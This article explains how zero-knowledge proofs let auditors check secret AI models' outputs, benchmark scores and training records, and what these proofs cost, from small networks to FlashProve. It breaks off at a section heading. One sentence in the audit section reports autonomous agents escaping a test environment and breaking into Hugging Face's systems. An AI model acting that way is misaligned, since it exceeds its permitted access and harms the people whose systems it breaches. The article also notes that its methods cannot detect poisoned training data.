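# Zero-knowledge proofs for auditing AI models

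## How a zero-knowledge proof can check a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers have studied these proofs since the 1980s, and *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on their use in machine learning going back to 2017. In machine learning, the secret is usually the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that are set during training and determine how the model responds to an input. Many companies guard their weights as trade secrets. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can show an outsider that its secret model produced a particular answer, or reached a particular score on a test, without sharing the weights.

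### The audit problem

When a developer announces that a model scored 90% on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), people outside the company mostly have to trust the number. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, describe two ways a developer can cheat. The developer can invent a score when no model with that performance exists, or test one model and serve another. South and colleagues consider the second more dangerous and compare it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In their example, a vendor tunes a model for safety, reports the safety results, and then gives customers the untuned version because it performs better.

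Something close to the second case happened in April 2025. According to The Decoder (2025), LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, said it had ranked a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customized to please human voters. Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental", so this was closer to unclear disclosure than to concealment. The evidence against unofficial resellers is more damning. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 model offerings from three such resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint check, which uses a model's replies to guess which model it is. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Fingerprint checks can be wrong, though, and the behaviour of unofficial resellers is weak evidence of what the large laboratories do.

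An outsider can rarely confirm which model a provider is running by querying it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to tell four open models from cheaper copies that store their weights at lower precision. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A provider can also swap the model for only some requests, which no single response would reveal. Statistical tests over many responses do better, but the one in *API-TAIL* (2026) scores each response under the claimed model, so the tester needs a copy of that model, which an outsider doesn't have if the weights are secret.

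Releasing the training data, the random seed and the final weights would let anyone replay the training and check the result. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) points out that this would end the secrecy the company wanted, and that some data, such as medical records, often cannot be released at all. The paper also considers multi-party computation, in which several parties compute jointly without showing each other their data. It roughly estimates that training even an eight-layer image network this way, with protection against cheating, could take 5 petabytes of communication and cost $450,000 in network fees.

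That leaves a third party whom both sides trust. It would have to see the trade secrets, understand model training in depth and keep its own systems secure, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues think that in many cases no suitable party exists. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Frontier AI Auditing*, noting that companies already open their books to financial auditors under strict terms. They want AI auditors to get similarly deep access, which current practice does not provide. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days on seven questions agreed beforehand. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the researchers could not query the main model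 involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

### Prover, verifier and commitment

In a zero-knowledge proof, the company that holds the model is the prover, and whoever checks the proof (an auditor, a user, a regulator) is the verifier. The prover first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of one exact set of weights. A simple way to make a commitment is to run the weights through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of digits.

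A commitment must be binding, meaning the prover cannot later find different weights with the same fingerprint. It must also be hiding, meaning nobody can learn the weights from it. A hash of the weights alone is not fully hiding, because an outsider who suspected that the secret model was a copy of a public one could hash the public weights and compare the fingerprints. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues therefore hash the weights together with a random number, called a salt.

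Because the commitment is binding, it matters when the prover makes it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the company commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test material, so the company cannot tune the model to the questions.

The prover claims that C(x, w) = y. C is a circuit, meaning a computation rewritten as a list of arithmetic constraints. The input x and the output y are public. The witness, w, consists of the values that satisfy the circuit, including the private ones. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, give the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. The threshold is x, the applicant's income is w, and y is "true". The benefits office learns that the applicant qualifies without seeing the income. When the proof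 is about a hidden model, w includes the model's weights instead.

Most of the systems relevant to auditing use a zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge). This is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check, and it requires no back-and-forth between the prover and the verifier.

Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement can produce a proof that the verifier accepts. Knowledge soundness means that a prover with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted unless it has a witness. A prover counts as having a witness if a procedure called an extractor could compute the witness by working with the prover's own program.

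Plain soundness guarantees only that a witness exists, which is a very weak guarantee when the model is hashed. A hash is far shorter than the weights, so enormous numbers of different weight files share each hash, and some of them would almost certainly give whatever output the prover wanted. Nobody can find those files in practice, so the proof has to guarantee that the prover knows a witness.

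Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about the private values beyond what the public input and output already reveal. Formally, a proof has this property if a simulator, a program without the witness, could produce messages that look just like those of a real proof. If it can, the real messages cannot be leaking the witness. A succinct proof is small, and checking it takes much less work than repeating the computation. In a non-interactive proof, the prover publishes one message, which anyone can check later. The ISO/IEC (2026) guidelines on zero-knowledge proofs cover completeness and soundness.

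### Turning a neural network into a circuit

Proof systems of this kind calculate with the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime. Results wrap around like hours on a clock, so p counts as 0. Numbers with this arithmetic form a finite field. Numbers at the top of the range represent negative numbers. For example, p − 1 represents −1, because adding 1 to it gives p, which counts as 0.

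Weights are usually fractions, so the prover uses fixed-point arithmetic, multiplying each weight by a fixed scale factor and rounding the result. With a scale factor of 1,000, 0.25 becomes 250. Multiplying two scaled numbers applies the factor twice, so 0.5 × 0.25 becomes 500 × 250 = 125,000, and the prover has to divide by 1,000 to get 125, which stands for 0.125. Division with rounding has no direct counterpart in a finite field, so the prover supplies the quotient and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that 125,000 = 1,000 × 125 + r, with r between 0 and 999.

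Waiwitlikhit and colleagues lay out the whole computation as a grid of cells and apply three kinds of constraint. One requires two cells to be equal. Another requires a polynomial in the cells of a row, which is a formula made of additions and multiplications, to equal zero. The third requires a group of cells to match an entry in a fixed list called a lookup table. Polynomials handle most of a neural network, which consists largely of multiplication and addition. Lookup tables handle the non-linear functions in between, such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Language models also need exponentials and inverse square roots, and Liang and colleagues use lookup tables for those too.

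A single neuron with weights 2 and −1 and input (3, 4) can illustrate the method. Its weighted sum is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 4 = 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. To keep the arithmetic small, this example uses p = 101 and a scale factor of 1.

| Cell | Ordinary value | Stored value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input, x₁ | 3 | 3 | Public |
| Second input, x₂ | 4 | 4 | Public |
| First weight, w₁ | 2 | 2 | Private |
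| Second weight, w₂ | −1 | 100 | Private |
| Weighted sum, z | 2 | 2 | Private |
| Output, y | 2 | 2 | Public |

The first constraint is z − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ = 0. In stored values, 2 × 3 + 100 × 4 = 406, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 101, so z must be 2. The second constraint is that the pair (z, y) appears in the ReLU table. That table pairs each number from 0 to 50 with itself, and each number from 51 to 100 (these stand for −50 to −1) with 0. The pair (2, 2) is in the table. The third constraint requires the weights to match the commitment. In South and colleagues' system, the circuit also computes the hash of the weights, and the verifier compares it with the published hash.

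Suppose the prover wants to claim an output of 5. The pair (2, 5) is not in the table. Changing z to 5 breaks the first constraint, and changing the weights to make the sum 5 gives the wrong hash. A proof for a real network repeats these steps for every neuron, with a much larger prime.

The commitment, the table and the circuit are also public. The circuit shows the model's architecture, meaning the number and kind of its layers, and South and colleagues and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues both acknowledge that their systems reveal this. The outputs can reveal more, even when the proofs leak nothing. Anyone who sees the neuron turn (3, 4) into 2 knows that 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 2. If the prover also shows that (1, 1) gives 1, then w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the two equations yield the weights 2 and −1. A large model has far too many weights for such simple algebra, but Goyal and colleagues note that people can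 reverse-engineer some characteristics of a model through ordinary queries.

### Why the proof is short, and what a trusted setup is

A verifier who checked each cell of the grid would need the weights and would have to do as much work as running the model. The prover instead encodes the columns of the grid as polynomials, so that "every constraint holds" becomes a claim that two polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so if the verifier picks a random point from a field whose prime has 77 digits, a false claim passes with a probability of at most one in 10⁷⁰. The prover commits to the polynomials before the verifier picks the point, then reveals their values there with evidence that they match the commitment. The prover also adds random terms to the polynomials so that these values don't leak the weights.

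This check still requires the prover and verifier to send messages back and forth. To avoid this, the prover can derive the "random" point from a hash of its own earlier messages, a technique that Scaramuzza and colleagues describe, called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. Because the prover cannot predict the hash, it cannot prepare a false claim that happens to hold at that point.

Some polynomial commitments, including the kind used by South and colleagues and by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, depend on public parameters computed from a secret random number. Anyone who kept that number could forge proofs, so in a trusted setup many people generate the parameters together, and the result is safe if at least one of them destroyed their share of the secret. The setup that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues rely on had about 75 participants. Proof systems based on hash functions, such as zk-STARKs, need no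 such secret, but their proofs tend to be larger.

### What an accepted proof means

If the verifier accepts the proof for the neuron, it knows that the prover knows weights that match the published commitment and give the output 2 when the public circuit is run on the input (3, 4). This is a proof of inference (running a trained model). The circuit uses fixed-point numbers, so for a real model the proof applies to a rounded copy. South and colleagues report that the copy's outputs can differ from the original's by a few percent when the prover trades accuracy for speed.

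The proof doesn't show where the weights came from, so the company could have copied them from a competitor instead of training them as it says. Ruling that out requires a proof of training, which shows that the weights result from a stated procedure on committed data. Liang and colleagues call their system a proof of training, but it covers only how the finished model performs.

The proof also doesn't show that the answer is right. If a model labels a photograph of a dog as a cat, the company can still prove that the model's output was "cat". South and colleagues concede that a proof made after the fact shows only that the provider has a committed model that could have given the answer, not that this model produced the answer the customer received at the time. They suggest checking enough varied answers that a provider who regularly used a different model would probably get caught.

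A proof can show that a score is correct even if the benchmark is a poor test. A developer can train a model to do well on one benchmark but badly elsewhere, then serve exactly that model, and every proof will pass. A developer can also mislead people by choosing which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identifies 27 private model variants that Meta tested on LMArena's ranking before it released Llama 4, at a time when some providers could test several variants and withdraw the scores they disliked. If a company proved only its best variant's score, the proof would be valid, but the public would not learn about the other variants.

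A model's score can also depend on its harness, the program that passes tasks to the model and handles its replies. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the harness from ARC Prize, the benchmark's organizer, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. If the circuit contains only the model's arithmetic, the verifier still has to find out which harness the company used.

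## Proving a benchmark result and a training record

A benchmark score summarizes many inferences, so a company that wants to prove the score has to prove each inference and then prove that it calculated the score correctly from them. South and colleagues do this for a model with fixed weights. With ZkAudit, a protocol designed by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the company can also prove how it trained the weights. Proving the training takes far more computation, but it lets an auditor ask questions about the training data.

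### From a model file to an attestation

South and colleagues built their system on ezkl, an open-source tool from the company EZKL, where two of them work. EZKL's *Getting Started* describes the same sequence of commands that an evaluation uses:

1. The company saves its trained model in ONNX, an open file format that stores a model as a graph of operations.
2. The tool generates settings for the circuit, including how finely to round the numbers. The company can tune these for accuracy or for lower computing cost. South and colleagues chose lower cost for their larger models.
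3. The tool compiles the graph into a circuit and combines it with the public parameters from the trusted setup. This produces a proving key, which can be very large, and a small verification key that anyone can use to check proofs.
4. The company runs the model on the test set in the ordinary way, and the tool converts each input and output into a witness. The company can check at this point how much accuracy the rounding has cost, before it pays for any proofs.
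5. The tool makes a proof for each test question. Each proof comes with the model's output and the hash of the weights.
6. The company packages the proofs into an evaluation attestation and publishes it.

The verifier checks every proof and confirms that they all carry the same hash. It must also compare the inputs with the published test set, because a company could otherwise leave out the questions its model got wrong.

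ONNX has many types of operation, but ezkl builds all of them from four kinds of constraint: running dot products, running sums or products, element-by-element arithmetic, and lookup tables. One example is finding the largest number in a list, which a classifier does when it picks the label with the highest score. Suppose the scores are 2, 5 and 3, and the prover claims the maximum is 5. The circuit subtracts 4 (one less than the claimed maximum) to get −2, 1 and −1, and ReLU turns these into 0, 1 and 0. The circuit then requires every result to be 0 or 1, which means no score is above 5, and at least one result to be 1, which means 5 is in the list. A claim of 6 would give three zeros, and a claim of 3 would give 0, 3 and 1, so both would fail.

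The company also has to choose what to keep secret, and the default settings are wrong for a benchmark. According to EZKL's *Visibility*, the tool keeps the input and weights private by default and publishes only the output. The prover can then pick any input and weights that produce the output it wants. For a benchmark, the input has to be public and the weights hashed. The company can also fix the weights in the circuit during setup, which makes proving faster but lets anyone who gets the proving key extract the weights. Each new version of the model then needs a new verification key.

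### Three ways to combine the proofs

The simplest attestation is a bundle of all the proofs with the verification key. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the bundle for the full test set was under 100 MB. South and colleagues also describe two ways to use an aggregation circuit, which proves that all the other proofs are valid.

| Method | What the verifier sees | Extra work for the company |
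|---|---|---|
| Bundle of separate proofs | Every output | Almost none |
| Aggregation circuit that keeps the outputs | Every output, with one proof | A circuit that can become quite large |
| Aggregation circuit that computes the score | Only the score, or another agreed summary | A custom circuit for each type of model and metric |

If a company publishes all of its model's outputs, a competitor can train a copycat model on them, but outsiders can also look for problems that the company did not report. For example, an attestation for a facial recognition system might include only its overall accuracy, but an auditor with the outputs could find that the system works much better on white and male faces. If the attestation contains only the score, the auditor has to ask for a new attestation, which takes as much work as the original evaluation, and must also check the code that calculates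 the score, since a mistake there would make a valid proof misleading. An aggregation circuit that keeps all the outputs has little use in an audit, and South and colleagues recommend it mainly for posting results to a blockchain.

Hiding the outputs is harder for language models. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token needs its own proof. The company can generate the whole answer first and then prove the tokens in parallel. On HumanEval, a benchmark that runs the code a model writes, a bundle of these proofs is enough to show that the committed model wrote the code, and the verifier can then run the code to test it. To hide the code, the company would need a circuit that checks the order of the tokens, executes the program and tests its output.

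### Challenging the model that customers use

An attestation shows that a good model exists, but customers also want to know that their answers come from that model. A proof of inference with the same weight hash as the attestation would be much stronger evidence of this than querying the model, but generating the proof takes far longer than generating the answer.

South and colleagues therefore propose "predict, then prove". The provider sends the answer immediately, keeps the witness, and generates the proof seconds or minutes later. For high-risk decisions, the customer could wait for the proof before acting. Otherwise, the provider could prove only the answers that someone challenges, at random or because they look suspicious.

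Suppose a provider secretly sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model. Each random challenge has a 95% chance of landing on an honest answer, so the chance that 60 challenges all do is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The customer therefore has about a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. The number of challenges needed depends on how often the provider cheats, not on how many requests it handles. If the provider substitutes only 1% of requests, 60 challenges give the customer a 45% chance of catching a substitution, and a 95% chance requires 299 challenges.

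This calculation assumes that the provider chooses which requests to substitute independently and at random, as in the formal model in *API-TAIL*. A provider that substituted only for certain customers would never fail a challenge from anyone else. The provider also must not know in advance which answers it will have to prove. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the auditor poses as an ordinary user and reveals itself only after the answer arrives.

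The provider must commit to its answer before it learns the challenge. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) shows why, using a related system that splits one inference into pieces and proves a random sample of them. If the sample comes from a hash of the provider's own commitments, the provider can fake a piece, check whether the sample includes it, and try again until it doesn't. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore want the challenge to come from the auditor or a public source of randomness after the commitment. They also note that a provider can refuse to respond to an inconvenient challenge, so the customer and provider need to agree beforehand on what a refusal means.

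The least realistic assumption is that a substituted answer always fails its challenge. If the cheaper model gives the same answer as the committed one, the provider can still produce a valid proof for it. Two image classifiers might agree on 90% of inputs. In that case, only 0.5% of all answers would be impossible to prove, 60 challenges would catch the provider 26% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would require 598 challenges.

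Long passages of text are less likely to match, but even an honest answer may not match the circuit exactly, because graphics chips can give slightly different results each time they run a model. Guo and colleagues allow for this by measuring how far the model's scores for possible next tokens are from those of a high-precision reference copy. They set the threshold to flag at most one in 100,000 honest requests. Their test then caught at least 42% of the requests that went to a smaller model, but as few as 1.3% of those that went to a lower-precision copy of the right model. At these rates, if 5% of requests were substituted, a 95% chance of detecting at least one would take about 140 challenges for the smaller model and 4,600 for the lower-precision copy. Their prototype ran the check in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that signs a statement about which program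 it ran, rather than using a zero-knowledge proof.

Where the law requires audits, South and colleagues suggest that the provider could pay for the challenges. Otherwise, users could pay a fee c for each challenge and receive a reward of c/p if the provider fails it. If p is the chance that a challenge exposes a substitution, users break even on average. If p is 5%, the reward would be 20 times the fee. But users of an honest provider would get only reassurance for their fees, since no challenge would earn a reward.

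### Proving how a model was trained

South and colleagues do not cover training, which is much harder to prove than inference. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, training runs for a long time, carries its state from one step to the next and often involves randomness. ZkAudit proves training by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, in which a program repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, measures the model's error on them, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The protocol works as follows:

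1. The company commits to each training example separately, sorts the commitments and publishes them.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the order in which training will use the examples.
3. For each batch, the company proves that it computed the model's outputs, the error and the new weights correctly. Training starts from random weights or from a public model that someone has already trained.
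4. The company publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights.
5. An auditor proposes a function F(data, weights). If the company agrees, it computes F on the committed data and weights, and publishes the result with a proof.

The random order in the second step prevents a dishonest trainer from arranging the examples so that the model undetectably behaves differently on particular inputs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that a hash of the whole dataset could replace the public random numbers. That looks weaker in practice, because a trainer could keep altering one example until the hash produced an order it liked, much as in the attack that Lim and Yong measured.

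A training record may contain millions of proofs, and forging any one of them would break it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that relying on so many proofs lowers the protocol's security from 128 bits to roughly 100, so an attacker would still need about 2¹⁰⁰ operations.

### Rounded division

Each training step changes the weights by a tiny amount, typically the gradient (the direction that reduces the error) multiplied by a learning rate such as 0.01. With fixed-point numbers, imprecise rounding can erase much of that change. Earlier proof systems rounded down when dividing, so 7 ÷ 4 (1.75) became 1.

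ZkAudit rounds to the nearest whole number instead. To show that a ÷ c rounds to b, the prover supplies b and a remainder r that satisfy

2a + c = 2cb + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For a = 7 and c = 4, the left side is 18. Since 18 = 8 × 2 + 2, b = 2 and r = 2. A prover who claimed b = 1 would need r = 10, and one who claimed b = 3 would need r = −6, both of which are outside the allowed range. The constraint works because dividing 2a + c by 2c gives a/c + ½, and rounding that down is the same as rounding a/c to the nearest whole number. However, checking the range of r takes a much larger lookup table.

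Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested both kinds of division on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The smallest of three image networks had the right label among its top five guesses 70.4% of the time with rounded division, compared with 59.1% when rounding down. Rounded division improved the other two networks' results by 10.6 and 9.6 percentage points. The networks were already trained, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues take the results as a sign that rounding down would hurt training too.

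Softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, needs more than rounding. Suppose two exponentials are 0.5 and 1, so the probabilities should be 1/3 and 2/3. With a scale factor of 1,000, the circuit stores 500 and 1,000. Dividing each by their sum, 1,500, and rounding gives 0 and 1, which stand for probabilities of 0 and 0.001. ZkAudit multiplies the exponentials by the scale factor once more before dividing, which gives 333 and 667. Without its improved softmax, the image models failed to train.

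With these changes, accuracy on three image datasets stayed within 0.7 points of ordinary training. The model scored 79.7% instead of 80.4% on flowers-102 (photographs of 102 kinds of flower), 49.8% instead of 50.4% on cars, and 38.5% instead of 39.0% on skin diseases. A recommender system trained on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, matched ordinary training.

### What the audits checked and cost

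Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated their costs by multiplying computing time by the price of a rented Amazon machine, $1.286 an hour. The cheapest audit checks for censorship in a recommender system. A user who suspects a platform is hiding a post asks where the model ranks it. The platform scores a random sample of other items and proves what share of them rank below the post. If the model ranks the post highly but it rarely appears in people's feeds, something other than the model may be suppressing it.

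Hoeffding's inequality tells the auditor how many items to sample. For N random samples, the chance that the measured share is wrong by e or more is at most 2exp(−2Ne²). Setting this equal to an acceptable risk d and solving for N gives

N = ln(2/d) / (2e²).

With d = 0.1, meaning a 10% risk of a larger error, ln(2/d) is about 2.9957. An error of 5 percentage points (e = 0.05) requires 2.9957/0.005 = 599.1, rounded up to 600 samples. An error of 1 point (e = 0.01) requires 2.9957/0.0002, or 14,979 samples. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used these sample sizes on MovieLens, and the audits cost $0.42 and $10.59. The actual errors were smaller, at 1.1 and 0.1 points, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case. The auditor or a public source of randomness should pick the sample, since a company that picked its own could choose items that make the post's rank look low.

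The copyright audit on flowers-102 cost $108, or about 10 cents per training image. The company computes a numerical description of each image and proves that none is too similar to the copyright holder's work. Without the training record, the company could leave a copied image out of the dataset it shows the auditor. But the record only goes back to the starting weights, so if the company began with a public model, the audit cannot show whether that model's original training data included the work.

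Proving every training step is impractical for large language models, so Liang and colleagues offer a weaker check that takes less computation. The company proves how well its committed model predicts a passage that the auditor chooses. If the model predicts the passage unusually well, it may have memorized the passage, but this is only weak evidence that the passage was in the training data.

The most expensive audit, at $8,456, was counterfactual. The company trains the MovieLens recommender twice, changing the data or the training settings the second time, and proves how the recommendations differ. Most of the cost comes from proving the two training runs, so one run costs around $4,200. The $0.42 censorship audit therefore seems to cover only the sampling and exclude the cost of the training record. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that $8,456 is less than 0.1% of the $13 million that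 an S&P 500 company's financial audit costs on average. That comparison favors ZkAudit because the recommender covered only 6,040 users and 3,706 films. Even at that scale, the proofs would take one machine, priced at $1.286 an hour, about nine months.

### Poisoned data and other limits

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge two main limits of ZkAudit. It reveals the model's architecture, and it does not detect poisoned data, meaning training examples that someone has manipulated to make the model misbehave. If a company trains on poisoned examples and follows the protocol, every proof will still be valid. The proofs also do not show that the data is genuine. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that work on proofs of training generally assumes the committed dataset is authentic and leaves it to trusted sources or additional proofs to establish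 this.

One way to show where data came from is to have its source, such as a hospital, sign a hash of each record. EZKL describes this method for the inputs to a model. The verifier checks the signature separately and confirms that the proof uses the same hash. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) goes further for fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing language model on additional data. In its design, the proof fails if the company exceeds a quota or swaps in an example that the agreed data policy doesn't allow. Neither method would catch a poisoned record that came from an approved source.

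## What proofs cost for small networks and for large language models

In 2024, South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to make one proof for a nanoGPT, a miniature language model with 250,000 parameters. The proving key was 219 GB, or nearly 900 kilobytes per parameter. By November 2026, FlashProve, a prototype from the AI company Anthropic, could prove one-token answers from a model with 1.6 million times as many parameters in about nine seconds each.

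### Where the cost comes from

A prover has to encode all of a model's intermediate results as polynomials and commit to them, because they are part of the witness. A computer that is only running the model can discard each result after using it. Rothblum, a cryptographer writing on the company Succinct's blog, cites an estimate that general-purpose provers take 10,000 to a million times as long as the computation itself. Provers built for neural networks are much faster because they can use shortcuts for matrix multiplication.

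The witness grows with the size of the model and the length of the text. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for open models such as Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. For a text of 16,384 tokens, the witness contains about 600 billion values, and the proof needs about 700 billion table lookups. This data doesn't fit in the machine's memory, so the prover works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes values instead of storing them. Long texts also take longer to prove per token, because the attention layers compare each token with all the earlier ones. One text of 16,384 tokens took 1.57 times as long to prove as four texts of 4,096 tokens each.

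Non-linear functions take a lot of computation to prove because they need lookup tables, and higher precision makes the tables larger. A table that lists every 16-bit input has 65,536 rows, and each extra bit doubles that number. Lower precision reduces the computation but changes the model's behaviour. In Solberg's tests, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B predicted the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions.

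Generating text adds to the proving time if every new token needs its own proof. At the nanoGPT's proving speed, a 500-token answer would take 16 days. Newer systems wait until the answer is finished and then prove a single pass over the whole text. This works because a language model computes a prediction at every position in the text, so one pass includes its prediction for each token of the answer.

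Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one because the verifier tests the committed polynomials at only a few random points, and the number of tests grows slowly as the witness gets larger. When Solberg increased the input from one text of 4,096 tokens to four such texts, proving time rose from 92.5 to 253 seconds, but checking time on one processor core rose only from 19 to 27 seconds.

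VerInf, an open-source prover, took 14.3 hours to prove a 1,000-token pass through Llama 4 Maverick, the model that Anthropic later used for FlashProve. The proof was 93.6 GB, and checking it took 17.7 hours, longer than generating it. These figures come from *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), an account of FlashProve's technical report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

### Faster proof methods

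Many recent systems rely on the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check the total of a huge table without adding up the entries. Suppose a table contains 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the prover claims they add up to 10. The prover labels the entries (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) and commits to the polynomial g(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y, which equals the matching entry at each label.

1. The prover adds up the entries over y but leaves x open, which gives 4 + 2x. The verifier substitutes 0 and 1 for x and gets 4 + 6 = 10, as claimed.
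2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, so the expression equals 14. The prover sends g(5, y) = 8 − 2y, and the verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 14. They do, since 8 + 6 = 14.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 3, which gives 2. It then asks for the committed polynomial's value at (5, 3), which is 3 + 5 − 6 = 2.

A prover who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false expression in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so a random x would almost certainly leave the prover defending another false total, and the last value would not match the commitment. A table with a million entries needs only 20 rounds. The sum-check suits neural networks because multiplying two n-by-n matrices the usual way takes about n³ multiplications, but proving the result adds work proportional to only about n².

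Lookups have improved too. With a method called LogUp, the prover shows that every value aᵢ appears in a table with entries tⱼ by stating how often it used each entry, mⱼ, and proving that

Σ 1/(X − aᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(X − tⱼ)

at a random X. The weakness of this method is that numbers in a finite field wrap around. If p = 101, a prover could use the same false entry 101 times, and its fractions would add up to 101/(X − a), which counts as zero. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, far below the number of lookups in a long proof, so Solberg splits the lookups into groups smaller than the prime.

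Arithmetic with a small prime is much faster than with the 77-digit primes of earlier systems because each number fits in a single machine word. But a sum inside the model can come close to a small prime. If the sum wrapped around, a prover could change the computation and still satisfy the constraints, so Sable's circuit also limits the size of every quantity.

### From zkLLM to Sable

zkLLM (2024) combined sum-checks with a new lookup method and a special protocol for attention. It ran on graphics chips (GPUs), and *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) credits its GPU code with making it the fastest system of its kind at the time. Proving a 2,048-token pass through the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 took 803 seconds.

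Other projects worked on making proofs smaller and easier to combine. ZKTorch (2025) divides a model into standard blocks, proves each with a specialized protocol and merges the proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies recursion, in which one proof shows that others are valid, to a version of the DeepSeek model. Its final proof stays the same size however large the computation is, and the system needs no trusted setup.

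DeepProve (2026), which also uses sum-checks, proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Dividing the work among several machines raises the proving speed to up to 1,855 tokens a minute.

| System | Model | Tokens | GPU | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | Yes |
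| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | No |

The differences between these times are not due only to better methods. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, but acknowledges that Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's. Sable also saves time by not hiding the weights. Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 such proofs, so Sable in its current form suits open models.

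The proving overhead (proving time divided by normal running time) depends on which software is used to measure the normal running time. Sable's overhead is 41 to 50 when Solberg compares it with his own software for running the integer model. It is about 90 compared with SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models.

### How FlashProve works

*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which researchers at Anthropic built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning that many of its layers contain alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only some of them. In Maverick, a component called the router picks one of 128 experts for each token, and one further expert handles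 every token, so each token uses only about 17 billion parameters.

The provider first commits to all 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this takes about 39 minutes and that the commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests. The number is limited because each batch of proofs reveals a few more masked pieces of the encoded weights, and the randomness that masks them eventually runs out. One H100 GPU running continuously would take nearly five years to reach that limit.

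The provider answers requests as usual and proves its answers later in batches. For each batch, it runs an integer version of the model over the finished text and records the witness, which includes only the experts the model used. The proof also shows that the router picked the right experts, without revealing which ones. The computer holds the weights in ordinary memory and moves them to the GPU in segments, so one 80 GB GPU is enough if the machine also has about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

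Batching reduces the proving time per request because requests in a batch share some of the work. One request takes about 58 seconds to prove, while a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds each. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists speeds of 17 tokens a second for single requests, 111 for batches of 24 and 123 for batches of 64, though the largest batches are unreliable on an 80 GB GPU.

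Each proof is 18.78 MB, which is fairly large because FlashProve builds its proofs from hash functions. Verifying a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on a single thread, and the verifier doesn't need a GPU or the model's weights.

Making a proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model in vLLM, a common program for serving models. This comparison covers only prefill, the stage in which a model processes its input. It is fair for one-token answers, where prefill is nearly all of the work. The overhead would probably be lower for long replies, because models generate tokens much more slowly than they process input tokens.

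### One token or a whole reply

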